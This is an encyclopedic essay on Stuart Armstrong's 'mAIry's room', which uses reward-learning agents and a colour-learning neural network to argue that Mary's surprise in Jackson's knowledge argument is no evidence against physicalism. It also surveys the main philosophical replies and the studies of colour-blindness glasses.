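# Stuart Armstrong's "mAIry's room" and the knowledge argument

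## The knowledge argument and the main replies to it

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, posted the essay *mAIry's room* in March 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The essay takes a well-known thought experiment from the philosophy of mind, Frank Jackson's story of the colour scientist Mary, and replaces Mary with a learning machine, mAIry. Armstrong argues that the machine would go through something very like Mary's surprise at first seeing a new colour, and that the surprise is therefore no evidence against physicalism, the view that everything that exists, including minds, is physical or depends wholly on what is physical. Philosophers had been arguing over Mary for thirty-seven years by then, and had already defended most of the replies open to a physicalist.

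### Mary in the black-and-white room

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagines a brilliant scientist, Mary, who cannot leave a black-and-white room and can study the outside world only on a screen that shows no colours. Her subject is how the eyes and brain produce vision, and she has learned all the physical information there is about seeing colours. This includes which combinations of wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how the nervous system then makes the throat and lungs produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Then somebody lets her out or gives her a colour television. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something about the world and our visual experience of it. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that there is more information to have than that, and that physicalism is false.

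Jackson uses "physical information" broadly, to include physics, chemistry and biology as well as the functional role of a brain state, meaning what causes it and what it causes. A critic therefore cannot reply that Mary's books covered the eye but not the brain. On Jackson's account, she lacks knowledge of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how purple looks to the person seeing it.

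The idea predates Jackson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, C. D. Broad wrote in 1925 about an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the structure of atoms but still could not predict the smell of ammonia. Jackson admitted that simply claiming that no physical description captures the smell of a rose convinces only people who already believe it, and he hoped the Mary example would persuade the others.

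Jackson's conclusion made him a dualist, meaning that he believed conscious experience involves non-physical properties. He also accepted epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause these properties, called qualia, but qualia have no effect on the physical world. He left open whether they might affect other mental states. Critics objected that evolution would be unlikely to produce something with no physical effects, and Jackson replied by comparing qualia to the weight of a polar bear's coat. The weight slows the bear down, but a warm coat has to be heavy, and the warmth is worth it. Qualia might likewise be a by-product of brain processes that help us survive.

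### From missing knowledge to a missing fact

Talk of "information" hides a jump in the argument, because the word can mean what somebody knows or what there is to be known. Spelled out, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument runs:

1. Before her release Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
2. Therefore she knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
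3. There is some knowledge about human colour vision that she does not have before her release.
4. Therefore there are some facts about human colour vision that she does not know before her release.
5. Therefore there are non-physical facts about human colour vision.

The argument's last step is safe, because if Mary knows every physical fact and there is still a fact she doesn't know, that fact is not physical. The earlier step, from missing knowledge to a missing fact, is not safe, although it seems to be. Mary could lack some knowledge without there being any fact she doesn't know.

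Suppose John is in Amsterdam but believes he is in Venice, and has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam without knowing that *he* is. When his memory returns, he learns something of practical use, since he can stop trying to find his way around Venice. Yet most people would be reluctant to say that he has discovered a further fact about where people are. The same fact makes both his old thought, "John is in Amsterdam", and his new one, "I am in Amsterdam", true.

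If Mary's case is like John's, Jackson has shown only that physical knowledge is not the only kind of knowledge, which a physicalist can accept. To reach the conclusion he wanted, about what exists, he also needs the premise that what Mary learns is not something she already knew in another form.

A few philosophers reject an earlier step in the argument, the move from complete physical knowledge to knowing all the physical facts. Owen Flanagan distinguishes the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the languages of the physical sciences can express everything physical. If only the first claim is true, Mary could have read every possible textbook and still missed a physical fact. But it then becomes hard to say what "physical" means. Most physicalists have instead challenged the argument's account of what happens when Mary leaves the room.

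### Whether Mary would be surprised

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. In his 1991 version of the story, her captors try to trick her by making the first coloured thing she sees a bright blue banana. She knows what every colour does to her nervous system, so she recognises blue from her own reaction and tells them that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. Dennett argues that the usual ending, in which Mary learns something, seems obvious because we have not imagined what Jackson told us to imagine. Nobody can picture knowing everything about colour vision, so we picture someone who merely knows a great deal about it, and that person would learn something. Dennett does not claim to have proved that the story would end his way.

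The standard objection to Dennett grants that Mary could work out, on seeing the blue banana, that this is the colour people call blue. But she now has beliefs about *this* look, for instance that clear skies have it and ripe bananas do not, which she could not have had in the room. So her knowledge was incomplete. To block this objection, Dennett needs Mary to have the look in mind before she sees the banana, simply because she knows the physics. That is a much bigger claim than that she would spot the trick. A scientist born without any working visual system could presumably learn the same physics, and it is hard to believe that this would enable her to imagine blue. Dennett defended his reply again in a later paper, "What RoboMary Knows", and *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005) traces the disagreement to his claim that the question of what a subjective experience really is has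 no right answer. Anyone who accepts that claim will find little for Mary to miss, though few of Jackson's sympathisers would start from it.

Most people share Jackson's intuition that Mary does not know what it is like to see red before she sees it. In *Who knows what Mary knew?*, Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) presented a version of the story to members of the general US population, and 82.1% gave this answer. It was common across demographic groups, so the intuition is not a product of philosophical training. This does not show that Dennett is wrong, because he argues that nearly everybody imagines Mary incorrectly, and a large sample can share that mistake. Daniel Stoljar has a milder worry of the same kind, that we lack complete physical knowledge and so are badly placed to say what somebody who had it could work out.

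### Abilities instead of facts

David Lewis accepts that Mary gains something but denies that it is knowledge of a fact. His example in Lewis (1983), *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, is Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. If you have not tasted it, you do not know what it is like, and no lesson in chemistry or physiology will help. Lewis holds that a materialist must not describe what the taster gains as information, because information, as he understands it, rules out possibilities. If tasting Vegemite ruled out possibilities that complete physical knowledge had left open, there would be possibilities that are physically identical but differ in some other way. Lewis writes that this "would be defeat" for the materialist.

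Lewis says that the taster gains the abilities to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict by imagining it whether she would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. His *What Experience Teaches* (1988) adds remembering. Lewis credits this view, the ability hypothesis, to Laurence Nemirow, who developed it in a 1979 doctoral dissertation. On this view, Mary gains know-how, which lectures would not be expected to teach, but no new propositional knowledge (knowledge that something is the case).

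Lewis's postscript also describes a machine, thirty-six years before mAIry. It has a data bank that stores what people tell it and draws conclusions, joined to a pattern recogniser that makes a template of any pattern it meets and applies the template to later ones. Such a device need not be able to make templates from descriptions. If it can't, then after receiving a full description of a pattern it has never met, it has the information but cannot recognise the pattern. Once it is shown the pattern, it makes a template and can recognise the pattern, though it has gained no information. Lewis suggests that we might be rather like this device.

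Earl Conee objects that a person can have the ability without the knowledge. In his example, Martha is very good at visualising shades between ones she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but somebody tells her that it lies midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she has seen. She is now able to imagine cherry red, but she does not know what it is like until she does so. Conee also argues that somebody who cannot visualise colours at all would still know what green is like while staring at a green thing, and so would have the knowledge without the ability.

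A defender might answer that Lewis appealed to a bundle of abilities, not just imagination. Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, concludes that the bundle fares no better. If knowing what red is like consisted in having all these abilities together, each would be necessary for it, but someone seeing red for the first time knows what it is like without yet remembering any such experience. That seems right, and it counts against identifying the knowledge with the abilities, but it does not show that the knowledge is factual. Conee himself thinks that Mary gains acquaintance with a quality, which in his view is neither know-how nor factual knowledge.

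### An old fact known in a new way

Most physicalists treat Mary like John in Amsterdam. They say she does gain propositional knowledge, but the fact that makes it true is one she already knew under a physical description. This is usually called the new knowledge/old fact view.

It adds to the Amsterdam case an account of the second way of knowing. A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience that a person normally forms by having that experience. Martine Nida-Rümelin's character Marianna, who has also lived without colour, illustrates what such a concept makes possible. Her keepers show her red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no sky or bananas. She can now wonder which of four coloured slides looks to her the way a clear sky looks to other people, and she may wrongly guess the red one. In the black-and-white room she could have recited that the sky looks blue, but she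 could not have made even that wrong guess. She now has new concepts, but she still has to look at the sky to find out how they fit with what she has read.

On the old-fact view, Mary's new phenomenal concept and her old physical one refer to the same physical property of the brain, but reasoning from either concept can't show that they do. This explains how she can know everything under the physical concept and still gain knowledge when she acquires the phenomenal one. It also explains why Jackson's conclusion is tempting. Because the two concepts are independent in thought, we seem able to imagine everything in Mary's textbooks being true while what she learns on release is false, though on the old-fact view this is impossible.

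The main objection is that, in familiar cases, we can think of one thing in two ways because it has two properties. A person can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, although both are Venus, because she thinks of Venus once as the bright body in the morning sky and once as the bright body in the evening sky. If Mary's two concepts work the same way, she picks out the experience by one property while she is in the room and by another afterwards. The second property is presumably how the experience feels, so the non-physical property returns as a property of the experience. David Chalmers, the best-known contemporary dualist, makes a version of this objection.

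Brian Loar replies that phenomenal concepts are concepts for recognising an experience when one has it. The physical property itself triggers them directly, so they do not need a second property, and this stops the regress. It is less clear whether the reply adequately explains Mary's case. A smoke alarm also responds directly to smoke, and critics such as Joseph Levine think that being triggered by a quality falls well short of having it present to the mind.

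### Jackson's change of mind

Jackson himself later became a physicalist, writing in *Mind and Illusion* that he had "capitulated". He had come to think the scientific case for physicalism was strong enough that the arguments from intuition against it must go wrong somewhere, and he set out to find where.

Jackson came to doubt the argument partly because of his own epiphenomenalism, the view that qualia have no effects. If that view is right, the look of red plays no part in causing Mary's belief that she is seeing red, or her exclamation, and it is hard to see how she could know about that look. By 1995 Jackson had concluded that we could not know about qualia if they were epiphenomenal, and that something must therefore be wrong with the argument.

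Jackson's diagnosis in *Mind and Illusion* starts from the way we describe experiences. When someone has an experience of a square thing, her experience represents that something square is in front of her. "Square" describes how the world would have to be for the experience to be correct, not anything in her mind. Jackson holds that "red" works in the same way, so the redness that impresses Mary is not a property of her experience that her textbooks omitted. If she thinks she has met a new property, she has mistaken how things are represented for how something is. She is in a new kind of representational state, and to know what that state is like is to be able to recognise, remember and imagine it. Jackson says that he agrees with Lewis and Nemirow on this.

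Jackson's version of physicalism is a minority view. Many physicalists hold that the physical facts determine what seeing red is like, although nobody could deduce it from them. Jackson thinks physicalists aren't entitled to that position, because they would have no reason to believe in anything that did not follow from the physical account. So he accepts the harder conclusion that Mary could, in principle, have deduced all the properties of seeing red while still in her room. He told Sobrado (2025), in *Conversation with Frank Jackson*, that he still feels the force of his old view and sometimes has to remind himself of the case for the new one.

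Some dualists think Jackson didn't need to abandon the knowledge argument. Robinson (2016), in *Why Frank should not have jilted Mary*, points out that the argument leads to epiphenomenalism only if we also assume that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that physical events need only physical causes. A dualist who rejects closure can accept the argument and still hold the common-sense belief that Mary exclaims because of how the colour looks. But some events in her brain would then have causes that her complete physics left out.

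## Armstrong's argument, step by step

### Knowing all about reward without getting any

Armstrong first put an AI in Mary's place in May 2016, in a short LessWrong post called "The AI in Mary's room". He imagined a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The reward is just a number that arrives through one input, the reward channel, and in Armstrong's story nothing is coming through it. The agent may still know everything about itself and the world. It can watch other agents, including ones identical to itself, collect their rewards, and can perhaps even increase those rewards or cut them off, but it gets no reward itself from any of this.

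Armstrong admitted that reward is closer to pleasure than to colour, so this agent resembles a Mary who grew up among puritans. He therefore added a version closer to Jackson's story, in which the AI can start certain subroutines only by meeting a certain stimulus. It can know exactly which subroutines the sight of red would start, and how they would change it, without entering the state they produce.

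He compressed the point into a formula. Let X be seeing red, let Y be the mental experience of seeing red, and let □ stand for "knowing all about". Then □(X→Y) does not imply Y or, more simply, □Y does not imply Y. Logicians often use the box for "knowing *that*", and on that reading □Y does imply Y, since if you know that you have influenza, you have it. Armstrong needs the sense in which a virologist can know all about influenza without catching it. His longer formula is true on both readings, because someone can know that seeing red would produce the experience and never see red.

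A dualist can accept all of this. Jackson's point was that Mary seems to *learn* something, and the formula does not explain why entering a new state should strike her as a discovery. Armstrong's longer 2019 essay addresses that question more fully.

*mAIry's room* grew out of a conversation between Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, an AI researcher. They had planned a paper for a journal of philosophy or consciousness studies. By 2019 that seemed unlikely, so Armstrong posted the main ideas instead. In January 2021 he added a companion post with diagrams, "Short summary of mAIry's room". He also links to a series by another LessWrong writer, orthonormal, which begins with *Seeing Red* and features a simple artificial mind called Martha.

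Armstrong looks for the puzzling features of Mary's case in agents simple enough to understand completely. He argues that if these agents have those features too, most explanations of Mary's experience must also apply to them. He begins with an agent that is nothing like a person and works towards mAIry.

### Two agents that see each other's rewards

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximiser, which he calls "more an equation than an agent". AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, so Armstrong uses AIXItl, a computable version with limits on program length and running time.

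He imagines two of these agents, A_r and A_q. On each turn, both receive the same observation and see the same two rewards, r and q. They differ only in their goals, since A_r maximises the total of r and A_q the total of q.

A_r will give up some r now for information that might bring it more r later, but it will never give up r for the sake of q. It would sacrifice every future q, and even its knowledge of what q is, to raise its expected total of r by the tiniest amount. Armstrong also considers a bargain in which A_r learns which policy would have earned it the most r, but gets zero r from then on. A_r refuses as long as it expects some positive reward otherwise, because it could not use the knowledge to increase its reward.

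All of this follows directly from the definition of A_r, so we learn little about minds from it. Armstrong uses it to support the modest claim that an agent can treat an input as more than information. People treat pain this way too. They don't feel somebody else's pain as they feel their own, and they would not accept maximal pain in exchange for learning how they could have had maximal pleasure. Armstrong thinks calling the reward channels qualia would go too far, and says only that A_r "experiences" r in a stretched sense of the word.

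A_r still resembles Mary only slightly. Its choices reveal its goal, whereas Mary could be indifferent to purple and still be surprised by how it looks. Seeing purple also changes Mary, but A_r's goal stays the same when r arrives.

### A reward that rewires the agent

Armstrong's next pair of agents, T_r and T_q, do change. They use TD-lambda, a learning rule whose initials stand for "temporal difference". A TD-lambda agent keeps a value V(s) for each state s, its estimate of the reward still to come from there. When it moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it calculates a prediction error:

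δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Many versions also discount later rewards, which is left out here. The agent then corrects the value of the state it has just left, and of the states before it:

new V = old V + α × λᵏ × δ

Here k is the number of steps back to the state, with k = 0 for the state just left. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for earlier states.

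Suppose T_r passes through states A, B and C in that order, all with value 0, and receives a reward of 8 on leaving C, when the run ends. Let α and λ both be 0.5. The first two moves don't change any values, because the agent expected no reward and received none. On leaving C the error is 8, and this one error raises the value of C by 4, B by 2 and A by 1. Armstrong compares this to extreme pleasure or pain, which also rewires us at once and without our consent. The effect fades with repetition. On a second run, C already has a value of 4, so the same reward gives an error of only 4, and on the third run the error is 2.

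Suppose the reward of 8 goes to T_q instead. T_r observes this, but only as a feature of the state it has reached. If that state has value 0, the error is 0 and nothing changes. The other agent's reward affects T_r only if it helps predict T_r's own reward.

Armstrong adds that even then the immediate impact is rather small, because T_r has only reached a different state. The standard rule does not support this. Suppose T_r has learned that a reward of 8 for T_q usually leads to a reward of 6 for itself, so the state it has reached has value 6. The error is then 0 + 6 − 0 = 6, and C, B and A rise by 3, 1.5 and 0.75, exactly as if T_r had received 6 directly. The two inputs still differ, but less than Armstrong suggests. T_r's own reward enters the calculation whatever the agent has learned before, while T_q's reward has an effect only once the agent has learned to connect it to r.

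Armstrong's second claim is that a reward will change the agent's past estimates even if its size is expected. This claim matters more for the argument, because Mary and mAIry both know what is coming. Whether it is true depends on what "expected" means. The table gives four cases. In each, A, B and C begin with the same value.

| Starting value | Reward on leaving C | Prediction error | Change in C | Change in B | Change in A |
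|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |

If the agent's values already predict 8 and it receives 8, its values don't change, and Armstrong's claim is false. The last two rows describe an agent that has learned to predict 4 because it receives either 0 or 8 with equal probability. Either reward is within the range it has learned to expect, but still changes its values. Armstrong probably has something like this in mind, since he has just suggested that the agent might keep track of how variable its rewards are. But Mary knows precisely what will happen to her, while this agent knows only the spread of possible rewards.

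A better model of Mary would have two places for its predictions. If T_r also had a separate list of facts, someone could add the fact that leaving C gives a reward of 8 without changing the values of A, B and C from 0. The agent could then predict the exact reward, and even work out the coming changes of 4, 2 and 1 to those values. But the learning rule uses only the values, so all three changes would still happen when the reward arrived. Ordinary TD-lambda has no such list, but mAIry needs something like it.

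### mAIry and the purple flower

mAIry is a neural network that knows everything about light, cameras and the way neural networks represent colours, but has never received purple as input. Armstrong chose purple because "seeing red" or "seeing blue" might refer to what happens in the eye's receptors, whereas he takes seeing purple to be strictly a matter of perception in the brain. (No single wavelength of light looks purple.)

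In a real network, seeing purple would correspond to a pattern of activity across many nodes. Armstrong simplifies this to a single node, n_p, and says that the network has seen purple when the activation of n_p passes a threshold. mAIry can find n_p in itself and predict which stimuli would activate it. Since mAIry is still learning, its first sight of purple will probably also change many of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly one node affects another. mAIry can predict these changes too, and Armstrong uses a true-or-false variable, c_p, to record whether they have happened.

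mAIry can predict exactly how a picture of a purple flower would change its weights without undergoing that change. Call its present perceptual weights w. From w, the learning rule and the numbers that make up the picture, mAIry can calculate the change Δw that the picture would cause. Calculating Δw does not add it to w. The perceptual weights become w + Δw only when the network processes the picture as input and the learning rule acts on it, and c_p is then true.

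The effect of leaving the room depends on whether mAIry can alter itself. With full powers of self-modification, it could activate n_p directly and bring about the weight changes that make c_p true. With lesser powers, it might activate some low-level nodes that have a similar effect. Armstrong compares these methods to a human Mary operating on her own brain, hypnotising herself, or making herself dream of purple. A mAIry that has done this gains no information or knowledge from its first purple object outside, and nothing happens in it that could count as a "wow". It had already activated n_p in the room, and though knowing which node to activate was useful, that knowledge alone was not enough.

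A mAIry that cannot alter itself has a different experience, if "experience" is the right word. When it sees a purple flower, n_p activates strongly for the first time, and a wave of weight changes makes c_p true. Armstrong calls this mAIry's "wow" moment. mAIry predicted all of this but could not trigger it beforehand or prevent it once it saw the flower. Armstrong thinks the same is true of Mary.

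This assumes, though Armstrong does not say so, that mAIry keeps its descriptive knowledge apart from its perceptual weights, and that acquiring the knowledge does not train those weights. He says that mAIry stores its knowledge as weights in a neural net. If the same weights hold both its facts about purple and its responses to purple, studying the facts might alter the responses. A network that had learned enough about colour might also generate purple pictures and train on them, and some or all of the changes behind c_p would then take place before it left the room. In Lewis's 1983 machine, the data bank is separate from the pattern recogniser by design.

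People seem to have a similar division, since reading about Vegemite doesn't give anyone the taste of it. Other networks might not have one, but Armstrong needs only one example of a purely physical machine that could know all the physical facts and still be surprised by purple.

### Glasses for colour-blindness

Armstrong also mentions what he takes to be real cases like Mary's. He writes that some people with red-green colour-blindness suddenly start seeing new colours when they put on the right glasses. He says this happens because two of their three types of cone, the cells in the eye that respond to colour, are almost identical and nearly always fire together, and the glasses separate their signals.

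The explanation makes sense for people with anomalous trichromacy, a common inherited deficiency. In normal colour vision, the two types of cone respond most strongly to wavelengths about 25 nanometres apart. According to *Color contrast adaptation and compensation in color deficiencies*, the gap is between 1 and 12 nanometres in anomalous trichromacy. Blocking the wavelengths where the two responses overlap most could make the signals easier to tell apart. Other colour-blind people lack one type of cone, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *do color blindness correcting glasses work* rules out any change in colour perception for them.

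The trials give little support to the idea of sudden new colours. Five months before Armstrong's essay, Gómez-Robledo, Valero and colleagues reported on 48 people who tried EnChroma glasses, the best-known brand, in *Do EnChroma glasses improve color vision for colorblind subjects?* (2018). EnChroma's online test had recommended the glasses to all of them. On the Ishihara test, in which people read numbers made of coloured dots, they failed an average of 18.60 plates without the glasses and 18.46 with them. Asked to name 21 colours, they disagreed with normal observers on an average of 7.58 without the glasses and 7.41 with them. Thirty of the 48 lacked a type of cone, so the average is not a fair test of Armstrong's mechanism, but the other 18 showed no clear gain either. According to the university's press release, *Scientists debunk the effectiveness of EnChroma glasses for colorblind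 people* (2018), only one participant, a woman with a very mild deficiency, noticed any improvement in the colours around her.

Later studies of the same brand were mostly negative too. Pattie-Mayne, Aston and Jordan (2022), in *Do EnChroma glasses improve performance on clinical tests for red-green color deficiencies?*, tested 86 colour-deficient people and found no overall improvement. Álvaro, Linhares and colleagues (2022), in *Coloured filters can simulate colour deficiency in normal vision but cannot compensate*, tested 16 adults and found that they did not get significantly better at telling colours apart or naming them. The adults made slightly fewer errors on the Ishihara test, an average of 16.33 instead of 18.13, but more than three errors is a fail, and nobody's diagnosis changed.

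Other lenses may do better. *Effects of color-enhancing glasses on color vision in congenital red-green color deficiencies*, a study of 51 people, found that both EnChroma and a rival brand, VINO, had a statistically significant effect, but only VINO's was large enough to be useful. For *Effects of Notch Filters in Correcting Color Vision Deficiency*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) made their own lenses and tested them on twelve men. Ten improved at arranging coloured caps in order, by between 6.67% and 50%, and two got worse. But when the first lenses did not help, the researchers tried others and tested again, which made it more likely that some of the improvement was due to chance. They concluded that the lenses mainly increase contrast and do not restore normal colour vision.

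*Adaptive Changes in Color Vision from Long-Term Filter Usage* (Werner, Marsh-Armstrong and Knoblauch, 2020) reports the result most favourable to Armstrong. Seven people with anomalous trichromacy wore EnChroma glasses for several hours a day, and the researchers measured how strongly they responded to red-green contrast with the glasses off. By day 11 the response had risen by an average of 71%. It did not rise in two wearers with normal vision, or in an eighth colour-deficient man who wore plain grey lenses. One wearer reported that he could now see hints of red in his girlfriend's brown hair without the glasses.

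If this holds up, new input caused a change in the visual system that outlasted the input, which is similar to c_p becoming true. It would also contradict the American Academy of Ophthalmology's view that any benefit ends when the glasses come off. But the sample was very small, and one of the researchers owns shares in EnChroma. The change was also gradual, taking about six days to get halfway, and the test measured how strong a colour contrast looked, not whether anyone saw a new colour.

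People with anomalous trichromacy are poor analogues for Mary. Many of them describe colour experiences much like everyone else's, so they have not been deprived of colour as Mary was in her black-and-white room. They also don't know all the physical facts about colour vision, as she does. Armstrong could drop the example without weakening his argument about mAIry, because no step relies on it.

### From mAIry to physicalism

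With its assumptions filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. mAIry is a purely physical system that knows all the physical facts about seeing purple.
2. Having this knowledge does not activate n_p or make c_p true.
3. When mAIry first sees purple, n_p activates strongly and c_p becomes true, though mAIry predicted both.
4. What happens to mAIry is relevantly like what happens to Mary when she says "wow".
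5. So a purely physical system that knows all the physical facts could react as Mary does.
6. So Mary's reaction is not evidence against physicalism.

The last step is sound if we use "evidence" in the usual sense, where an observation counts against a theory when it is less likely if the theory is true than if it is false. If a purely physical Mary would cry "wow" anyway, her cry is no less likely under physicalism than under dualism, so it gives us no reason to prefer either. Armstrong notes that a critic could avoid this conclusion by supposing that mAIry is itself non-physical. The critic would then have to find something non-physical in a network whose every operation we could write down, so a dualist may prefer to dispute the fourth step.

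Armstrong also denies that the "wow" supports epiphenomenalism. In mAIry, purple light activates n_p, which changes the weights, and the new weights affect what mAIry does afterwards. If the activation of n_p is the counterpart of Mary's experience, then the experience helps to cause what she says about it. Jackson, when he was a dualist, could not say that the look of red helps to cause what Mary says about it.

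Armstrong ends by suggesting that qualia are "very real", and distinct from pure information, though still entirely physical. This claim goes further than the sixth step. Showing that Mary's surprise is no evidence against physicalism does not show that physicalism is true, or identify the felt look of purple with anything in a network. Armstrong had declined to call the AIXItl agents' reward channels qualia. For mAIry to support his claim that qualia are physical, the activation of n_p and the changes that follow must be more than a good analogy for what Mary feels.

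## What mAIry gains, and whether that answers the dualist

Armstrong begins his essay by asking whether Mary learns anything when she leaves the room and, if not, what her exclamation is about. In mAIry's case, he answers that n_p activates and the weights change, but he does not say whether this gives mAIry any knowledge. A dualist can also agree that this would happen but deny that it has anything to do with how purple looks.

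### Whether mAIry learns anything

A summary of *mAIry's room* by LessWrong member Chris Leong distinguishes explicit knowledge, which a person could state, from implicit knowledge, which lies in the strengths, or weights, of the brain's connections. On Leong's reading, Mary gains no explicit knowledge from seeing blue, but some of her implicit weights change, so that when she next sees a blue object, part of her brain connects it with the label "blue". In mAIry, the list of facts would stay the same while the perceptual weights changed from w to w + Δw.

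This fits the ability hypothesis, on which Mary gains know-how but no new facts. But mAIry gains little from being able to attach the right label, because it can already find n_p and check whether it is active. It could label purple correctly the first time it saw it, much as Dennett's Mary recognises the blue banana. The new weights would only let it reach the same answer faster.

A LessWrong discussion of the same puzzle showed what Leong's reading has to assume. One participant imagined a Mary who has never touched anything hot but knows all about heat and has trained herself to recoil from hot things. The participant thought this Mary would arguably learn nothing from touching a hot stove. Another replied that this follows only if a new experience gives people nothing but automatic responses. Most people would expect her to learn how a burn feels, however good her reflexes were. The first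 participant also noted that the example is not a clean test, because she could use other pains she has felt to imagine this one.

Another commenter in 2019 thought that Armstrong had missed the point of Jackson's story. The commenter said that when Mary says "So that's what red looks like!", she is expressing a wordless belief that she could not have formed before. The variable c_p is nothing like that belief, because mAIry could define c_p in the room, know that it was false and predict exactly what would make it true.

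Armstrong replied that the variable only stands for the changes in the network. He wrote that parts of mAIry's brain are active as never before, causing it to "learn" what purple looks like, and asked how this differs from a belief without words. The commenter answered that a belief is, roughly, something you can attach a probability to. That is the right kind of answer, because a belief can be mistaken, unlike a change in weights.

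The commenter also suggested a repair in which mAIry stores a memory of its first sight of red and becomes nearly certain that red looks like *that*, where "that" refers to the memory. This claim could be false, because somebody might have tampered with the memory, or shown mAIry a green apple and told it that people call the colour red. mAIry could not have completed the claim in the room, because it could at most have written the sentence with a pointer to a memory that did not exist yet. The commenter agreed with Armstrong that none of this threatens physicalism, since a physical machine could do all of it.

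With this repair, mAIry's case fits the new knowledge/old fact view. The machine gains a belief, but the belief is true because of a physical state that the machine had already described in other terms. The empty pointer also resembles a suggestion by Derek Ball and Michael Tye, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They argue that Mary has the concept of seeing red even in her room, because people can borrow a concept from others who understand it better. Torin Alter replies that she doesn't master the concept until she sees red. Likewise, a machine with an empty pointer could use the word "purple" in its reasoning but would still lack whatever the memory supplies.

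Armstrong does not choose between these readings. He writes that a mAIry that has already altered itself gains no extra knowledge from seeing its first purple object, which suggests that an unaltered mAIry does gain some. Yet he ends by calling qualia "distinct from pure information", which is closer to the ability hypothesis. His conclusion about physicalism doesn't depend on the choice, because either reply would block the inference from missing knowledge to a missing fact. But each reply has difficulties that the mAIry example does not resolve.

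The self-modifying mAIry illustrates one of these difficulties. At first it had never been in the state of seeing purple, but it already had the *ability* to produce that state without light from a purple object. If knowing what purple is like were just being able to call up the experience, mAIry would have known before it modified itself. Armstrong thinks it had to use the ability first. Conee's example of the woman who could visualise cherry red, but had not yet done so, raises the same problem for the ability hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that activating a node by hand is closer to brain surgery than to imagination, and that mAIry still could not remember purple.

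A dualist can accept all of this. If Mary operated on her own brain and saw purple in her black-and-white room, Jackson could say that she learned what purple is like then, rather than when she left the room. The example rules out the idea that Mary gets extra information from coloured objects, but his argument doesn't depend on that idea.

### The parity argument

Armstrong's case against the dualist rests on treating Mary and the machine alike. *Seeing Red* makes the same move with its simple artificial mind, Martha: if Mary's story were a valid argument against reducing the mind to physical processes, it would work equally well against Martha. Applied to mAIry, the argument is:

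1. mAIry knows all the physical facts about seeing purple, and still gains something when it first sees purple.
2. If Mary's gain shows that she has non-physical properties, then mAIry's gain shows that mAIry has them too.
3. mAIry has no non-physical properties.
4. So Mary's gain does not show that she has non-physical properties.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the word "something" in the first premise is ambiguous. If it covers any gain at all, the changes to mAIry's weights make that premise true. The second premise, however, requires mAIry to gain the same kind of thing as Mary. A dualist can therefore ask whether purple looks like anything to mAIry, and can reply to either answer.

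Suppose mAIry feels nothing. When n_p crosses its threshold, the weights change and the machine outputs "wow", but purple doesn't look like anything to it. Mary's exclamation was about how purple looks. mAIry reproduces the exclamation but not the experience the argument is about, so the second premise fails. Such a machine also doesn't show that Jackson's reasoning is invalid. A counterexample must make the premises true and the conclusion false, and one of Jackson's premises is that Mary lacks some knowledge about experience. If mAIry has no experience, it has no corresponding knowledge to gain.

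Ismael and Rovelli's *A response to Mary* (2025) makes the point with even simpler machines, several small robots that move around a room, each with a light bulb on top. When a robot reaches a certain spot, its bulb turns on and stays on. Every robot's memory records the positions of all the robots and which bulbs are lit. A robot "knows" a fact if the fact is in its memory, and it "knows what it is like" to be at the spot if it has been there, in which case its bulb is on. A robot called Mary can then know all the relevant physical facts, and later come to know what the spot is like, without anything non-physical happening.

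The example works because it defines "knows what it is like" so that a lit bulb counts as knowledge, which nobody would otherwise think. Ismael and Rovelli accept that their argument fails for someone who insists that knowing what an experience is like is more than being in a physical state, but they say that this person is assuming physicalism is false, not proving it. This is a fair reply to Jackson, who set out to refute physicalism, because a physicalist needs only a consistent account of Mary to resist him. But the account has to be of Mary, who seems to find something out, and the robots do not show that a physical change of state can amount to finding something out.

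### If mAIry does feel something

If purple does look some way to mAIry, the second premise is much stronger, but the dualist can reject the third and say that mAIry also has non-physical properties. Chalmers defends a version of dualism that allows this in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He argues that any system with the right functional organisation has the same sort of experience, whatever it is made of, and that running an appropriate computer program would produce a conscious mind. In his view, experience comes with the organisation because of natural laws, though these laws may not be physical.

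Being able to write down every operation in mAIry's network does not help the physicalist. Chalmers would accept that a human brain could be described just as completely, and he would not expect to find experience in either description, just as Jackson did not expect Mary to find it in her textbooks. A physicalist who says that mAIry *obviously* has only physical properties is relying on an intuition about machines, and a dualist can ask why that intuition deserves more trust than the one about Mary. It is also unclear whether mAIry has the right organisation. For simplicity, Armstrong reduced seeing purple to one node and a threshold, and Chalmers's principle does not specify how much of a human mind could be missing before experience disappeared too.

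Answering questions under his essay, Armstrong said he would be persuaded that another person's experience was like his own if they described it as he would, without his having told anyone about his, or if he could predict their behaviour by assuming they felt as he did. Neither test works well on mAIry. It knows everything about human perception, so it could describe purple as people do whether or not it felt anything.

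The case does challenge dualists who think that the look of purple helps to cause Mary's exclamation. They can hope that brain science will one day find a step in her reaction that physical causes don't explain. But arithmetic on mAIry's weights and inputs produces every step of its "wow". These dualists must say either that mAIry feels nothing or that its feelings have no part in its "wow". In either case, a physical process alone can produce the exclamation.

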